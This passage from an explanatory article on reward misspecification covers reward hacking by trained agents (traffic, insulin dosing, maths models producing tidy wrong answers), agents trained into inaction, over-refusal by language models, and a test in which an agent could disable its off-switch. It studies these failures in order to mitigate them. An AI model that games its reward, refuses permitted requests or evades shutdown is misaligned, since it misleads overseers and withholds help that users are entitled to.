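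The robot can pick one worst candidate for a whole route or a separate one for each step. Picking one for each step is more cautious, and it was substantially more reliable in the researchers' trials. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited sample of candidates. Picking at each step requires only that the sample include a pessimistic candidate for each type of terrain, whereas picking once for the route requires a single candidate that is pessimistic about all of them.

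### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps and measured how often the robot entered lava. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of the squares on the test maps were lava.

In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava, but the designer had never needed to assign it a reward. In a second version, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test maps one read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. The cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one in both versions, and in the second it headed for squares that both sensors identified as the target.

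The harder versions gave the robot 50 noisy readings for each square and no label for lava. When the designer fitted the reward directly to those readings, results were about as good as in the simple versions. When the designer first trained a classifier to sort squares into dirt, grass and target, every method did much worse, partly because the classifier could easily mistake a lava square for the target.

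The 2017 experiment showed that the idea worked on a toy problem. The method had to solve planning problems as part of its inference, which is slow in a large environment. It also assumed that the true reward was a weighted sum of features the robot could observe. An agent managing an epidemic could doubt the written value of closing schools for a year only if the length of the closure was among its features. The method can therefore help when the designer forgot to value an objective, but only if something in the data reflects that objective.

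### Staying close to a reference policy

Laidlaw and colleagues start from a base policy rather than trying to infer the true reward. This policy, which other researchers call the reference policy, could be a language model before reinforcement learning. Under their definition, a reward-hacking agent earns less true reward than the base policy does. They count a proxy as reasonable if its correlation with the true reward, *r*, is above zero across the situations and actions that occur under the base policy.

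A reasonable proxy can still differ from the true reward by any amount in situations the reference policy never reaches. Training often leads the agent into those situations, because a policy that only repeats familiar behaviour soon runs out of ways to raise the proxy. In the highway example, high average speed and short commutes are correlated under human driving, but the correlation disappears when cars block the ramp, which human drivers almost never do.

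The remedy is to charge the agent for leaving familiar territory. It maximises:

proxy return − λ × √χ²

Here χ², the chi-squared divergence, measures how much the two policies differ in the share of time spent on each combination of situation and action. It is the sum, over all combinations, of the squared difference in share divided by the share under the reference policy.

Dividing by the reference share makes the penalty larger when a new policy increases the share of situations that are rare under the reference policy. Suppose hospitals are overfull on 1% of days under the reference policy and on 20% under a new one. Then χ² is 0.19²/0.01 + 0.19²/0.99, or about 3.65. If the new policy instead raises the share of days with mild closures from 40% to 59%, χ² is only 0.15. Both changes are 19 percentage points, but after taking the square root, the penalty for the first is about five times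 as large. The penalty is infinite if the new policy leads to a situation that never occurs under the reference policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this penalty gives a guarantee. If each improvement over the reference policy is measured in standard deviations of the reward concerned, then:

true improvement ≥ (proxy improvement − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)) / *r*

When the correlation *r* is 0.8, the policy with more mild closures is certain to be a true improvement if it raises the proxy by more than 0.23 standard deviations. The policy with more overfull hospitals must raise it by more than 1.15 standard deviations. The penalty needed grows as the correlation falls and is zero when the correlation is perfect.

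The designer can't calculate *r* without knowing the true reward, but can sometimes estimate it. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if a reward learned from human ratings has a mean squared error of at most 20% of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8. The designer has to measure the error on behaviour from the reference policy.

### Why a penalty on actions is weaker

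Developers who train language models on human feedback already use a related penalty. It compares the probabilities that the new and old models give to each response, usually with a measure called the KL divergence. For a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations and actions, because the answer does not affect which prompt comes next.

Small changes in a policy's actions can add up over a long task. Suppose a reference policy has a 1% chance of lifting a lockdown each day and a new policy has a 2% chance. On any one day the two are nearly identical. After 50 days, the chance that the lockdown has ended is about 40% under the first and 64% under the second. In a medical example from Laidlaw and colleagues, an agent that doses insulin is rewarded for keeping costs down. It gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy each time,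 and the patient's glucose drifts far outside the healthy range.

They also prove that no penalty from a broad family based on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in every environment. For any such penalty, they construct a case in which a policy gains penalised proxy reward but loses true reward.

Their second change replaces the KL divergence with χ². The KL penalty on a response grows in proportion to the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the new model to its probability under the old one, while the χ² penalty grows in proportion to the ratio itself. A response that has become a thousand times more likely is therefore penalized far more under χ², which makes it harder for the model to drift into high-scoring nonsense.

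### Results in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues call their algorithm ORPO (occupancy-regularized policy optimization). A second neural network learns to tell the two policies' experience apart, and its output provides an estimate of χ². The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with χ² used for both penalties. Higher is better, and the rows have different scales. (Traffic and glucose are in thousands.)

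| Environment | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same | Not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

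Training on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy in every environment. Training with the penalty on situations and actions did better than the reference policy in all of them. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

The pandemic result is much weaker. In this task, from Pan and colleagues, the proxy leaves out the political damage that some decisions cause. The penalty on actions stopped the agent from hacking the reward but did not improve on the reference policy. The penalty on situations and actions closed only 11% of the gap. A version that compared situations alone, using the KL divergence, closed 21%, though its results varied more between runs. Perhaps the best pandemic policies spend most of their time in situations that the reference policy seldom reaches. If so,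 any penalty strong enough to prevent hacking would also rule out those policies.

The "true" reward in the chatbot row was itself a reward model standing in for human judgement, larger than the one used as the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on the larger model because they had found that an agent could hack it too.

### A second group's test

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, reran ORPO in the same five environments and found two weaknesses.

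The first is that agents trained with ORPO still entered some situations that the reference policy never reached, where the penalty should have been high enough to keep them out. The network that estimates χ² had not been trained enough to detect these situations, and training it for longer greatly reduced the visits and made the policies more robust. The pandemic and glucose tasks showed no such visits, but Liu, Sun and Zheng caution that the network may have failed to detect them.

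The second weakness is that the published results use, for each method, the penalty strength λ that gave the most true reward. A designer who could measure the true reward well enough to do this would have less need of a proxy. However, ORPO with χ² did well over a fairly wide range of strengths, so a reasonable guess might be good enough.

Their own method combines the penalty with the worst-case planning of 2017. It considers every reward that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the reference policy, and looks for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them. With all rewards put on a common scale, the agent maximises:

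*r* × (proxy improvement) − √(1 − *r*²) × √(χ² − (proxy improvement)²)

This resembles ORPO's objective, but it subtracts the squared proxy improvement from χ², so the penalty is smaller for a departure that greatly improves the proxy. For example, if the policy with more mild closures raised the proxy by 0.3 standard deviations, the guaranteed true improvement would be 0.09 standard deviations, compared with 0.08 under the earlier formula.

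The new policies beat ORPO on worst-case reward, as expected, since they were trained to maximise it. A fairer test in the traffic and pandemic tasks used 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several levels of correlation. The new method had the highest average and the least variation across a wide range of these levels. However, Liu, Sun and Zheng still have no principled way to choose *r*, which affects what counts as the worst case.

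They also tried assuming that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. This rules out far-fetched candidates for the true reward and shows which weights would hurt a policy most. A designer could use those weights to revise the proxy. The advantage shrank when the true reward included features missing from training.

### When the reference policy is poor

A policy that stays close to a bad reference policy will share many of its faults. Suppose a health authority takes its own past decisions as the reference, and it has never used mass testing. Any policy with mass testing then carries an infinite penalty, however well it would work. Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee cannot show an improvement when improving requires something the reference policy never does. They also construct cases in which a better policy does only things the reference policy sometimes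 does, and the guarantee still does not show the improvement.

A poor reference policy also lowers the standard for success. If the policy ignores large outbreaks, an agent that does slightly better passes, even though thousands of people may die unnecessarily.

Defenders can answer part of this criticism. Even when the method can't guarantee a gain over the reference policy, its guarantee that the agent will do no worse is useful if the alternative is the collapse in the "proxy alone" column. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the reference policy is close to the best possible, a policy that improves on the penalised objective will be too. The approach therefore suits a task that people already do fairly well, such as driving, better than one for which nobody has a good policy to copy, such as responding to a new disease.

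### When caution favours inaction

Planning for the worst plausible reward can lead an agent to do nothing. Suppose an agent managing an epidemic is choosing between restrictions and no action, and two candidate rewards remain plausible. Restrictions score 5 points better than no action under the first reward and 1 point worse under the second.

If the designer sets the value of no action to zero under both candidates, restrictions are worth 5 or −1. The worst case is −1, so the agent does nothing, even though restrictions are better on average when the candidates are equally likely. If the designer instead sets the value of restrictions to zero, no action is worth −5 or 1, and the agent chooses restrictions. The ranking of the options under each candidate is the same in both cases, but moving the zero point changes the default, which the agent keeps unless an alternative is better under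 every candidate.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised this problem and compared three zero points. One assigns zero to the robot's starting position, so a very unsure robot stays where it is. They consider this desirable, and it probably is for a robot on a lawn, but it is not a safe default in an outbreak, which grows while the authority waits. Another sets zero at the average behaviour seen in training, so an unsure robot falls back on that behaviour. This worked best in their trials, probably because the training and test maps were similar.

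*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023), a later study that builds on the method, describes the cautious policy as one whose reward varies little across the plausible candidates. Low variation alone is a poor guide, because an action that is certain to be bad also has a reward that varies little. This study, too, lists comparison with a baseline as one way to plan.

The formula in Liu, Sun and Zheng's method makes the reference policy the default. That policy always scores zero, and the agent departs from it only if its worst-case score for doing so is above zero. If the reference policy is to do nothing, the default is again inaction.

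Supporters of the third position can answer that choosing a default is much easier than writing a complete reward. Many health authorities have an emergency plan that experts have already debated, and an agent that departs from it only for good reason could be useful and fairly safe. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also expect the uncertainty to be most valuable when it prompts the agent to ask questions, such as asking the designer about lava before crossing any. But an authority facing an outbreak that doubles every few days may not be able to answer in time, so it would still have to decide in advance what the agent should do while waiting for a reply.

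## Is doing nothing what the reward asks for, or a failure of learning?

Any of the three positions can produce an idle agent, through a heavy weight on the cost of acting, a strict limit or a cautious default. Doing nothing may earn the most reward, or the agent may have failed to learn a behaviour that earns more.

### The break-even chance of success

Suppose an agent can attempt a task or leave it alone. Success pays 10, failure costs 5 and inaction pays 0. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth on average:

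10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) = 15*p* − 5

This is positive only when *p* is above 1/3.

If no policy can succeed with a probability above 0.3, an attempt is worth at most −0.5 on average, and inaction is the best policy. More training would only reinforce that policy. A designer who wants attempts anyway has to change the rewards, for instance by reducing the penalty for failure from 5 to 4, which raises the value of an attempt at that probability to 0.2. But if a failure really does 5 points of damage, the agent should stay idle.

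Now suppose that practice could raise the chance of success to 90%, where an attempt is worth 8.5 points on average. A novice succeeds only 5% of the time, so its attempts average −4.25. These losses teach it to stop, and once it stops it gets no more practice. Inaction is then a failure of learning. If every ten attempts raised the chance by one percentage point, the agent would lose about 600 points before its attempts broke even on average. At full skill, it would earn them back in about 70 attempts.

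Changing the payoffs is a poor way to stop the agent from settling on doing nothing. The designer would have to cut the penalty for failure to about 0.5 to make a novice agent's attempts worthwhile. The trained agent would then make any attempt with more than a 5% chance of success.

### Pedestrians that save energy by standing still

Researchers in computer graphics train simulated pedestrians to fill the streets of films and games. A penalty on energy use tends to produce crowds that stand still, although it seems a natural reward because people tend to walk at the speed that uses the least energy for the trip. *Understanding reinforcement learned crowds* (Kwiatkowski, Kalogeiton and colleagues, 2022) and *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (Kwiatkowski, Pettré and colleagues, 2023) explain why this happens.

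A person moving at *v* metres per second uses this much energy per second, in joules per kilogram of body weight:

energy = 2.23 + 1.26*v*²

A person at rest uses 2.23 J/kg every second, and one walking at *v* metres per second uses 2.23 + 1.26*v*². Walking *d* metres takes *d*/*v* seconds, so the whole trip uses (2.23/*v* + 1.26*v*) × *d* J/kg. This is lowest at about 1.33 metres per second, where each metre takes 3.35 J/kg. A pedestrian who reaches the goal leaves the simulation and uses no more energy, while one who stands still keeps using energy at the resting rate until the episode ends.

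Standing still therefore uses less energy than walking whenever the time limit is less than twice the walking time. The 2023 experiments had a limit of 20 seconds, so the break-even distance is 13.3 metres. A pedestrian 10 metres from the goal uses 33.5 J/kg by walking there and 44.6 J/kg by standing still. At 15 metres, walking uses 50.3 J/kg and standing still again uses 44.6 J/kg.

Discounting makes this worse, because walking uses extra energy now to save energy later. With a discount factor of 0.99 per tenth of a second, energy used 20 seconds from now counts for 13% as much as energy used now. For the pedestrian 10 metres away, the discounted energy use is 19.2 for standing still and at least 21.6 for walking at any constant speed. Both papers report that standing still is the best policy at a typical discount factor of 0.99.

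The same reward can also keep an agent from learning to reach its goal, much as happens with the underpowered car that fails to climb its hill. A pedestrian that moves at random rarely arrives, so the only way it can find to reduce its penalty is to slow down.

Training on energy without guidance towards the goal performed badly in 2023. In a scenario where pedestrians cross a circle, it scored about 460, compared with 58 for the best method, on a measure where lower is better and not arriving adds a penalty. It is unclear from this result alone whether the reward favoured doing nothing or learning failed, since discounting had already made standing still attractive.

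A follow-up experiment separates the two explanations. Kwiatkowski and colleagues first trained pedestrians with a different reward until they headed for their goals, then switched to a penalty on energy alone. The pedestrians soon stood still with a discount factor of 0.99, but kept walking without discounting. They already knew how to reach their goals, so those that stopped did so because of the discounted reward, not because they had failed to discover how to get there.

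One proposed remedy penalises pedestrians that run out of time by the energy they would have needed to reach the goal. The simpler version assumes they would walk at the most efficient speed, which adds 3.35 J/kg for each remaining metre. Without discounting, this makes walking the better choice for the pedestrian 15 metres away, with a total penalty of 50.3 compared with 94.9 for standing still. But discounting reduces a penalty at the end of the episode to 13% of its size, and the trained agents crept towards the goal. The other version uses the pedestrian's own average speed, with a minimum of 0.1 metres per second. The penalty for a pedestrian that never moved is then 22.4 J/kg for each remaining metre, nearly seven times as much. This worked better, although fewer pedestrians arrived than when the reward function also rewarded progress.

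A large penalty for collisions can also stop a crowd. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues raised it to 20 points in a crossing with 50 pedestrians, most of them stayed where they were. The crowd also used the least energy of any they tested, so a designer who looked only at energy would have chosen this setting. Standing still may have been the best policy under this reward if some contact was unavoidable, but if skilled pedestrians could cross without touching anyone, learning had failed to find a better policy.

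### Penalties that arrive before any success

Li and Shi (2026), in *RLVP*, study language-model agents, such as an assistant that phones a bank to settle a customer's dispute. The assistant should also follow rules, such as calling only in business hours, but a reward based only on the outcome ignores them. As stand-ins for such work, their experiments used simulated system administration and customer service, shell commands from the TerminalBench benchmark, and mathematical proofs that the program Lean checks step by step. A rule engine penalises the agent for each action that breaks a rule and gives it a small reward for each action that fulfils one.

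Penalties need not make an agent passive. On TerminalBench, adding them to the outcome reward cut harmful actions from 3.71 to 0.66 per episode, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. (The model was small and solved only about a tenth of the tasks under either reward, so a more capable agent might behave differently.)

The training method does favour inaction at first. It runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a simplified example, four attempts all fail, with three, two, one and zero violations, and each violation subtracts 0.1 from the score. The attempt with zero violations did nothing. The average score is −0.15, so the idle attempt is 0.15 above it and receives the strongest reinforcement. If the attempt with three violations had succeeded and earned 1 point, it would have been 0.6 above the average and the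 idle attempt 0.1 below. Until the first success, the penalties alone determine what the agent learns, even if the full reward favours acting.

Li and Shi give four rules for designing penalties:

- Penalise specific actions that a program can check, and never a lack of progress. The cheapest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps.
- Keep the outcome reward as the main reason to act.
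- Pair each penalty with a credit for the action that complies, so that the agent learns what to do as well as what to avoid.
- Make sure the agent meets the compliant action early, through scripted demonstrations if necessary, and that it cannot fake compliance.

The first rule has an exception. In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) found that an agent learned to cross a corridor of 60 positions faster with a penalty on every step than with a reward at the far end. The penalty continued until the agent reached the goal, so the agent could not avoid it by staying put. Untried actions also looked better to the agent than those already penalised, which pushed it to explore.

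To see what happens without an outcome reward, Li and Shi trained a 30-billion-parameter model on Lean proofs under five rewards, with three runs each. Three of the rewards gave credit for valid steps or progress and had no penalty, and the model continued to prove theorems in every run. Under another reward, which only penalised failed steps, success fell to zero in all three runs.

Better learning would not have prevented what they call the inaction trap, because the model had already found the best policy. The reward contains only penalties, so no policy can score above zero, and a model that never attempts a step scores exactly zero.

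The remaining reward is a better example of a learning failure. It combined the penalty with a credit for progress. Two runs collapsed and the third reached perfect success. The reward was the same in all three, so the successful run shows that a useful policy existed, and it probably scored well above inaction. Three runs are thin evidence, and Li and Shi themselves rely on the pattern and not on the exact figures. (An AI coding agent carried out the experiments and wrote the paper under their direction.)

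Badly chosen rules can have a similar effect. In a simulated airline customer service task, an agent trained with general rules such as "confirm before calling" stopped taking risky actions within a few rounds of training. An agent trained on the outcome alone raised its average reward from 0.09 to 0.50, so training could find useful policies. Scoring one of those policies under the general rules would show whether the penalties had made inaction optimal.

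### Side-effect penalties that make inaction free

Some penalties treat inaction as harmless by design. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, propose attainable utility preservation, which discourages an agent from changing what it could achieve later. The designer supplies a main reward and several auxiliary ones, which can even be random. For each auxiliary reward, the agent estimates how well it could do after an action and how well it could do after doing nothing. It then receives:

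main reward − λ × (total change in auxiliary values) / (total auxiliary value after doing nothing)

Gains and losses both count as changes. Breaking a vase, for example, changes the value of every auxiliary reward that involves the vase. The number λ sets the penalty's weight.

The result depends on the baseline, the situation with which the agent compares its action. Turner and colleagues tested three:

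- The starting state. This charges the agent for changes that it did not cause, such as the moving hands of a clock. In one test, the agent interfered with a passing pallet that it should have left alone.
- The world as it would be if the agent had never acted. A robot with this baseline rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without the robot.
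- The result of doing nothing at the present step. This version avoided both faults, and it guarantees that inaction carries no penalty.

With the last baseline, a high λ can make inaction the best policy. In most of the tests, reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The agent can then pursue none of the auxiliary rewards, so the penalty is exactly λ and the net reward is 1 − λ. At the standard setting of 0.67, the agent gains 0.33 by finishing. At 1.2 it would lose 0.2, so doing nothing is better. Turner and colleagues report that the agent never finished this way when λ was above 1. They suggest that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful.

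Doing nothing is sometimes the right result. In another test, the agent could reach its goal only by disabling its off-switch, and the designers wanted it to accept shutdown instead. In an epidemic, though, this baseline would not penalise waiting, however fast the outbreak grew, so only the main reward could give the agent a reason to act.

### Refusal as inaction

Refusing a request is one way for a language model to do nothing. A refusal rarely causes harm directly, so a model trained only on a harmlessness score could score very well by refusing everything. Developers therefore reward helpfulness too, which creates another break-even point. If a useful answer scores 1, a harmful one scores −9 and a refusal scores 0, the model should answer only when the chance of harm is below 10%.

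Suppose a full answer to a chemistry question has a 15% chance of helping someone do harm. It is worth −0.5 on average, so the model refuses, and the 85% who asked for good reasons get no help. Now suppose the model can also give a general explanation without the dangerous details, which is worth 0.5 if it does no harm and has a 1% chance of harm. This explanation is worth about 0.4 on average, so refusal is no longer the best choice. A reward that scores only full answers and refusals can lead to over-refusal, in which a model turns down requests it could have handled safely.

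OpenAI's safe-completions training rewards intermediate answers like these. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes a reward that penalises unsafe output in proportion to its severity and gives credit for both direct and indirect help. The score depends on the safety of the answer, not on a guess about the user's intent. In controlled experiments and in a comparison of GPT-5 with the earlier model o3, this training made answers to dual-use questions (those with both harmless and harmful uses) safer, reduced the severity of the remaining failures and made the models substantially more helpful.

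Changing the reward led to more helpful answers, which suggests that the old reward caused some of the refusals but doesn't settle the question. GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more than this training, so the controlled experiments are better evidence. A graded reward may also be easier to learn from than a choice between two outcomes, which could account for some of the improvement. Helpfulness is only an indirect measure of over-refusal, and counting how many harmless requests each model refuses would be more direct.

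*ALTSTEER* (2026) cites evidence that safety training centred on refusal can be shallow and brittle. Its method makes refusals more useful by steering the wording of the response towards explanations and safer alternatives. It does not change which requests the model refuses, so a model that refuses too often will continue to do so.

### Scoring the idle policy before training

Before any training, a designer can compare the idle policy's score with the scores of an unskilled attempt and the best attempt they can construct. The table gives these scores for the examples above. The unskilled pedestrian walks at the efficient speed for 20 seconds without arriving, and energy use counts as a negative reward.

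| Case | Doing nothing | Unskilled attempt | Best attempt | If the agent stays idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task, chance of success up to 30% | 0 | −4.25 | −0.5 | The reward favours it |
| Task, chance of success up to 90% | 0 | −4.25 | 8.5 | It is in a trap |
| Pedestrian at 10 m, no discounting | −44.6 | −89.2 | −33.5 | It is in a trap |
| Pedestrian at 10 m, with discounting | −19.2 | −38.4 | −21.6 | The reward favours it |
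| Pedestrian at 15 m, no discounting | −44.6 | −89.2 | −50.3 | The reward favours it |

The designer has to use the same time limit and discount factor as in training. The two rows for the pedestrian at 10 metres differ only in discounting, but they lead to different conclusions.

The method has two weak points. "Best attempt" means the best one the designer knows of, so a low score may only mean that the designer hasn't thought of a better one. The comparison is also uninformative if every option earns the same reward, as in the flat region of the gated epidemic reward, where doing nothing and making a serious but insufficient effort both score zero.

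### Checking how much risk a reward accepts

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, offer eight checks for a written reward. Failing any of these four means that the reward has a fault:

- Bonuses for particular behaviour should not change which policy is best.
- The reward should agree with people where they agree that one outcome is better than another.
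- It should accept about as much risk as people would.
- It should not encourage a loophole that trained agents exploit, such as stopping a car before it merges.

The other four are warnings: missing outcomes, outcomes counted twice, a reward tuned by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem. A complete description would include the time limit and the discount factor, which made a large difference to the pedestrians.

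Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 papers on autonomous driving and found that at least 13 rewarded how the car drove instead of the results. One reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian.

The check on risk is the most useful one for inaction because it finds the break-even point. Suppose a completed trip scores 10, a trip with a collision scores −1,000 and staying parked scores 0. Driving is better than staying parked only if the chance of a collision is below 10/1,010, or about 1%. A skilled agent would accept nearly one crash in every hundred trips, which no passenger would tolerate. But a novice that crashes on half its trips averages −495 per trip, so it does far better by staying parked.

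A penalty of 10 million would lower the acceptable risk to about one crash in a million trips, but it would also lower the value of the novice's average trip to about −5 million. The penalty that suits a skilled driver is therefore the one most likely to stop a novice from learning.

### Introducing penalties gradually

One answer is to start with a mild penalty and increase it as the agent improves. Kwiatkowski and colleagues did something similar in 2023. For the first 200 training steps, they rewarded pedestrians for progress towards the goal and penalised them only for walking too fast, and after that they applied the full energy cost. In the circle scenario, the final cost was 58, compared with 75 when the energy cost applied from the start alongside the reward for progress.

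The first stage of training can also teach a bad habit. In a scenario where a large obstacle moves across the path, pedestrians trained in two stages first learned to rush in front of it. They then had trouble switching to waiting, which is more efficient, and their final cost was 111, compared with 85 for pedestrians penalised for energy use from the start.

Introducing a penalty gradually can help an agent avoid getting stuck while learning, but it cannot fix a reward whose final form favours inaction. For example, the pedestrians that stopped walking under the discounted energy penalty had already been through an easier first stage of training.

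### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping adds extra rewards to guide a learner. Most such additions can change the best policy, but Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed in 1999 that one kind does not. The designer assigns each situation a number, its potential Φ, which is usually higher nearer the goal. After each step, the agent receives this extra reward, where γ is the discount factor:

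γ × Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

The best policy stays the same because the extra rewards cancel. The first adds γΦ for the second situation. The next, after discounting, subtracts the same amount and adds γ²Φ for the third situation, and so on. If the designer sets the potential to zero at the end of the episode, only −Φ for the starting situation remains. Every policy begins in the same situation, so the extra rewards add up to the same total for all of them.

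For example, suppose an agent starts three steps from its goal, there is no discounting, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal. An agent that walks to the goal receives 1 extra point per step, for a total of 3. An agent that stands still receives no extra points until the time limit, when its potential goes from −3 to 0 and it receives all 3 at once. The totals are equal, but the walking agent gets its points right after each useful step, which makes those steps easier to learn. If a designer removes the idle agent's 3 points because they look absurd, the ranking of policies changes.

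Potential-based shaping can help an agent that is stuck doing nothing when a better policy exists. But if doing nothing is the best policy under the original reward, it remains the best policy after shaping.

Discounting had made standing still optimal, so Kwiatkowski and colleagues wanted to change the best policy. Their guiding term gives a reward of 3.35 for each metre of progress, leaves out the factor γ and makes no final adjustment. A pedestrian walking straight to the goal at the efficient speed uses 4.46 J/kg per second and receives 4.46 for progress, so the net reward is zero at every moment. Any other speed gives a negative net reward, and standing still gives −2.23 per second. Walking straight to the goal at the efficient speed therefore has a higher return than standing still or walking at any other speed, whatever the discount factor.

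A reward for progress helps only if the agent sometimes earns it. In software repair, Li and Shi considered giving credit for the share of hidden tests that an attempt passed. None of the 156 attempts they examined passed any of these tests, so every attempt would have received zero credit and the agent would have learned nothing from it.

### An experiment to tell the causes apart

The most informative test starts with a competent agent and keeps the reward unchanged:

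1. Obtain a policy that does the task acceptably, from demonstrations, hand-written rules or training on an easier reward.
2. Score this policy and the idle one under the written reward, with the time limit and discount factor used in training.
3. Train some agents from the competent policy and others from scratch, with several runs of each.
4. Score the policies that result.

If the agents trained from scratch are idle and score below the competent policy, they have failed to learn. If the agents that began with the competent policy become idle and their scores rise, the reward favours inaction. If they become idle and their scores fall, the learning algorithm is destroying good policies. In one of Li and Shi's proof experiments, for example, a run's success rate fell to zero after an unstable update, while another run with the same reward and settings finished at 100%.

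The second stage of the pedestrian experiment was a test of this kind. Li and Shi ran a similar test, in which an agent had to read a permissions file and request access before changing a protected file. If it skipped these steps, the system reported success but changed nothing. No method that relied on rewards alone found the right sequence, because the agent never tried it. After a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on every new example. Although these agents were not idle, the demonstration likewise showed that they could learn the right policy.

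The test is hardest to run when nobody has a competent policy, as with a new disease. A designer can then reduce the problem, perhaps to one region, two interventions and a few weeks, until a program can compare every policy. If doing nothing scores highest in this smaller problem, the designer should examine the reward before training further. Even if another policy scores higher, the reward may favour inaction in the full problem, where effects take longer to appear and are therefore discounted more.

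## Can a sum of sound rewards still mislead? Evidence from language models

In most of the failures so far, a score was missing or measured the wrong thing. The highway reward, for example, measured average speed when the designer cared about commuting time. Two papers from 2026 claim that training a language model on a sum of rewards can make it worse at its main task even when every reward is sound. If they are right, a designer who checks each reward separately can still end up with a bad model.

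### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Much of the evidence comes from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common way to train language models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to one prompt, and a program scores each of them. Every answer then gets an advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces it:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

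Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. PPO usually trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect, while GRPO uses the group average.

Developers with several objectives usually add up the rewards for each answer and then compare the totals. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a maths problem and can earn one point each for being correct, tidy and short enough. One answer is correct but untidy and too long, four are wrong but tidy and short, and three fail on everything. These answers score 1, 2 and 0 respectively, and the average across all eight is 1.125. The four tidy wrong answers have an advantage of +0.94 and the correct one has −0.13, so training makes the only correct answer less likely. An answer with all three qualities would have scored 3, but the model didn't write one.

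### A total that rose while accuracy fell

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with these three rewards, equally weighted. The format reward is 1 if the response is a reasoning block followed by an answer block, and 0 otherwise. The length reward is 1 up to 2,800 tokens (word fragments) and falls to 0 at 3,000, where the program cuts the response off.

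Between steps 35 and 40 of one run, the model switched to short, well-formatted answers that were mostly wrong. The average total reward still rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3, because the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of 2, while the accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

Yuan and colleagues argue that this kind of failure can sustain itself. Format and length are easier to learn than maths, so they improve first, and correct answers then become too rare for training to reinforce. With groups of eight answers per problem and all problems equally hard, a model that is right 25.8% of the time gets no correct answers in about 9% of groups. At 9% accuracy, the figure is 47%. Only format and length distinguish the answers in those groups.

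Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. For each reward, it multiplies three factors:

- Shortfall: ln(1 + e^(5 × gap)), where the gap is the average of all the rewards minus this one. It is large when the reward lags behind the others.
- Volatility: 1 + (standard deviation / average). It is large when the reward is still unstable relative to its level.
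- Stagnation: ln(1 + e^(−5 × recent change)). It is larger when the reward has stopped improving or is falling.

The program then scales the three products so that the weights average 1. It calculates the weights from moving averages so that one unusual batch does not swing them. If those averages were 0.09 for accuracy and 0.94 for both format and length, the shortfall factor alone would give accuracy a weight of 2.61 and the other two 0.20 each. A correct but untidy and overlong answer would then score 2.61, and a tidy, short but wrong one 0.39. With equal weights of 1, they would score 1 and 2.

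The table gives test results for one model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, averaged over three sets of competition-style problems. DRBO is an earlier adaptive method, and the version used here raises the weight on whichever rewards have recently improved most.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Equal fixed weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
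| Fixed weights, accuracy counted double | 45.92 | 97.17 | 97.06 | 80.05 |
| DRBO | 51.15 | 95.59 | 95.48 | 80.74 |
| AMRP | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Equal weights do not always cause a collapse. With a second model, DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base, they raised accuracy from 8.49 to 15.87, and AMRP raised it to 18.60. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, also argue for changing the weights during training, but their fixed-weight baselines held up well. They used GRPO to train a larger model for accuracy, brevity and clarity, with the weight on accuracy at a half, a third or a quarter. Accuracy was between 83.2% and 83.7% in all three cases. (These figures average the checkpoints on each run's Pareto front, so they leave out any that were worse on every objective.)

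### Wrong weights, or training that got stuck?

One explanation for the drop from 55.92 to 37.53 is that the objectives were right but the weights were wrong. The equal-weight model scores higher than the AMRP model on the plain average of the three criteria, 75.35 to 66.75, and equal weights reward that average. The AMRP model is better only if a point of accuracy is worth more than about 2.1 times as much as a point of format or length. Most people with a maths question would probably value accuracy that highly, so equal weights poorly represented what they wanted.

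Yuan and colleagues give a different explanation. An answer that is correct, tidy and short scores 3, so equal weights do not favour wrong answers. Training got stuck on answers that score 2 and never reached those that score 3.

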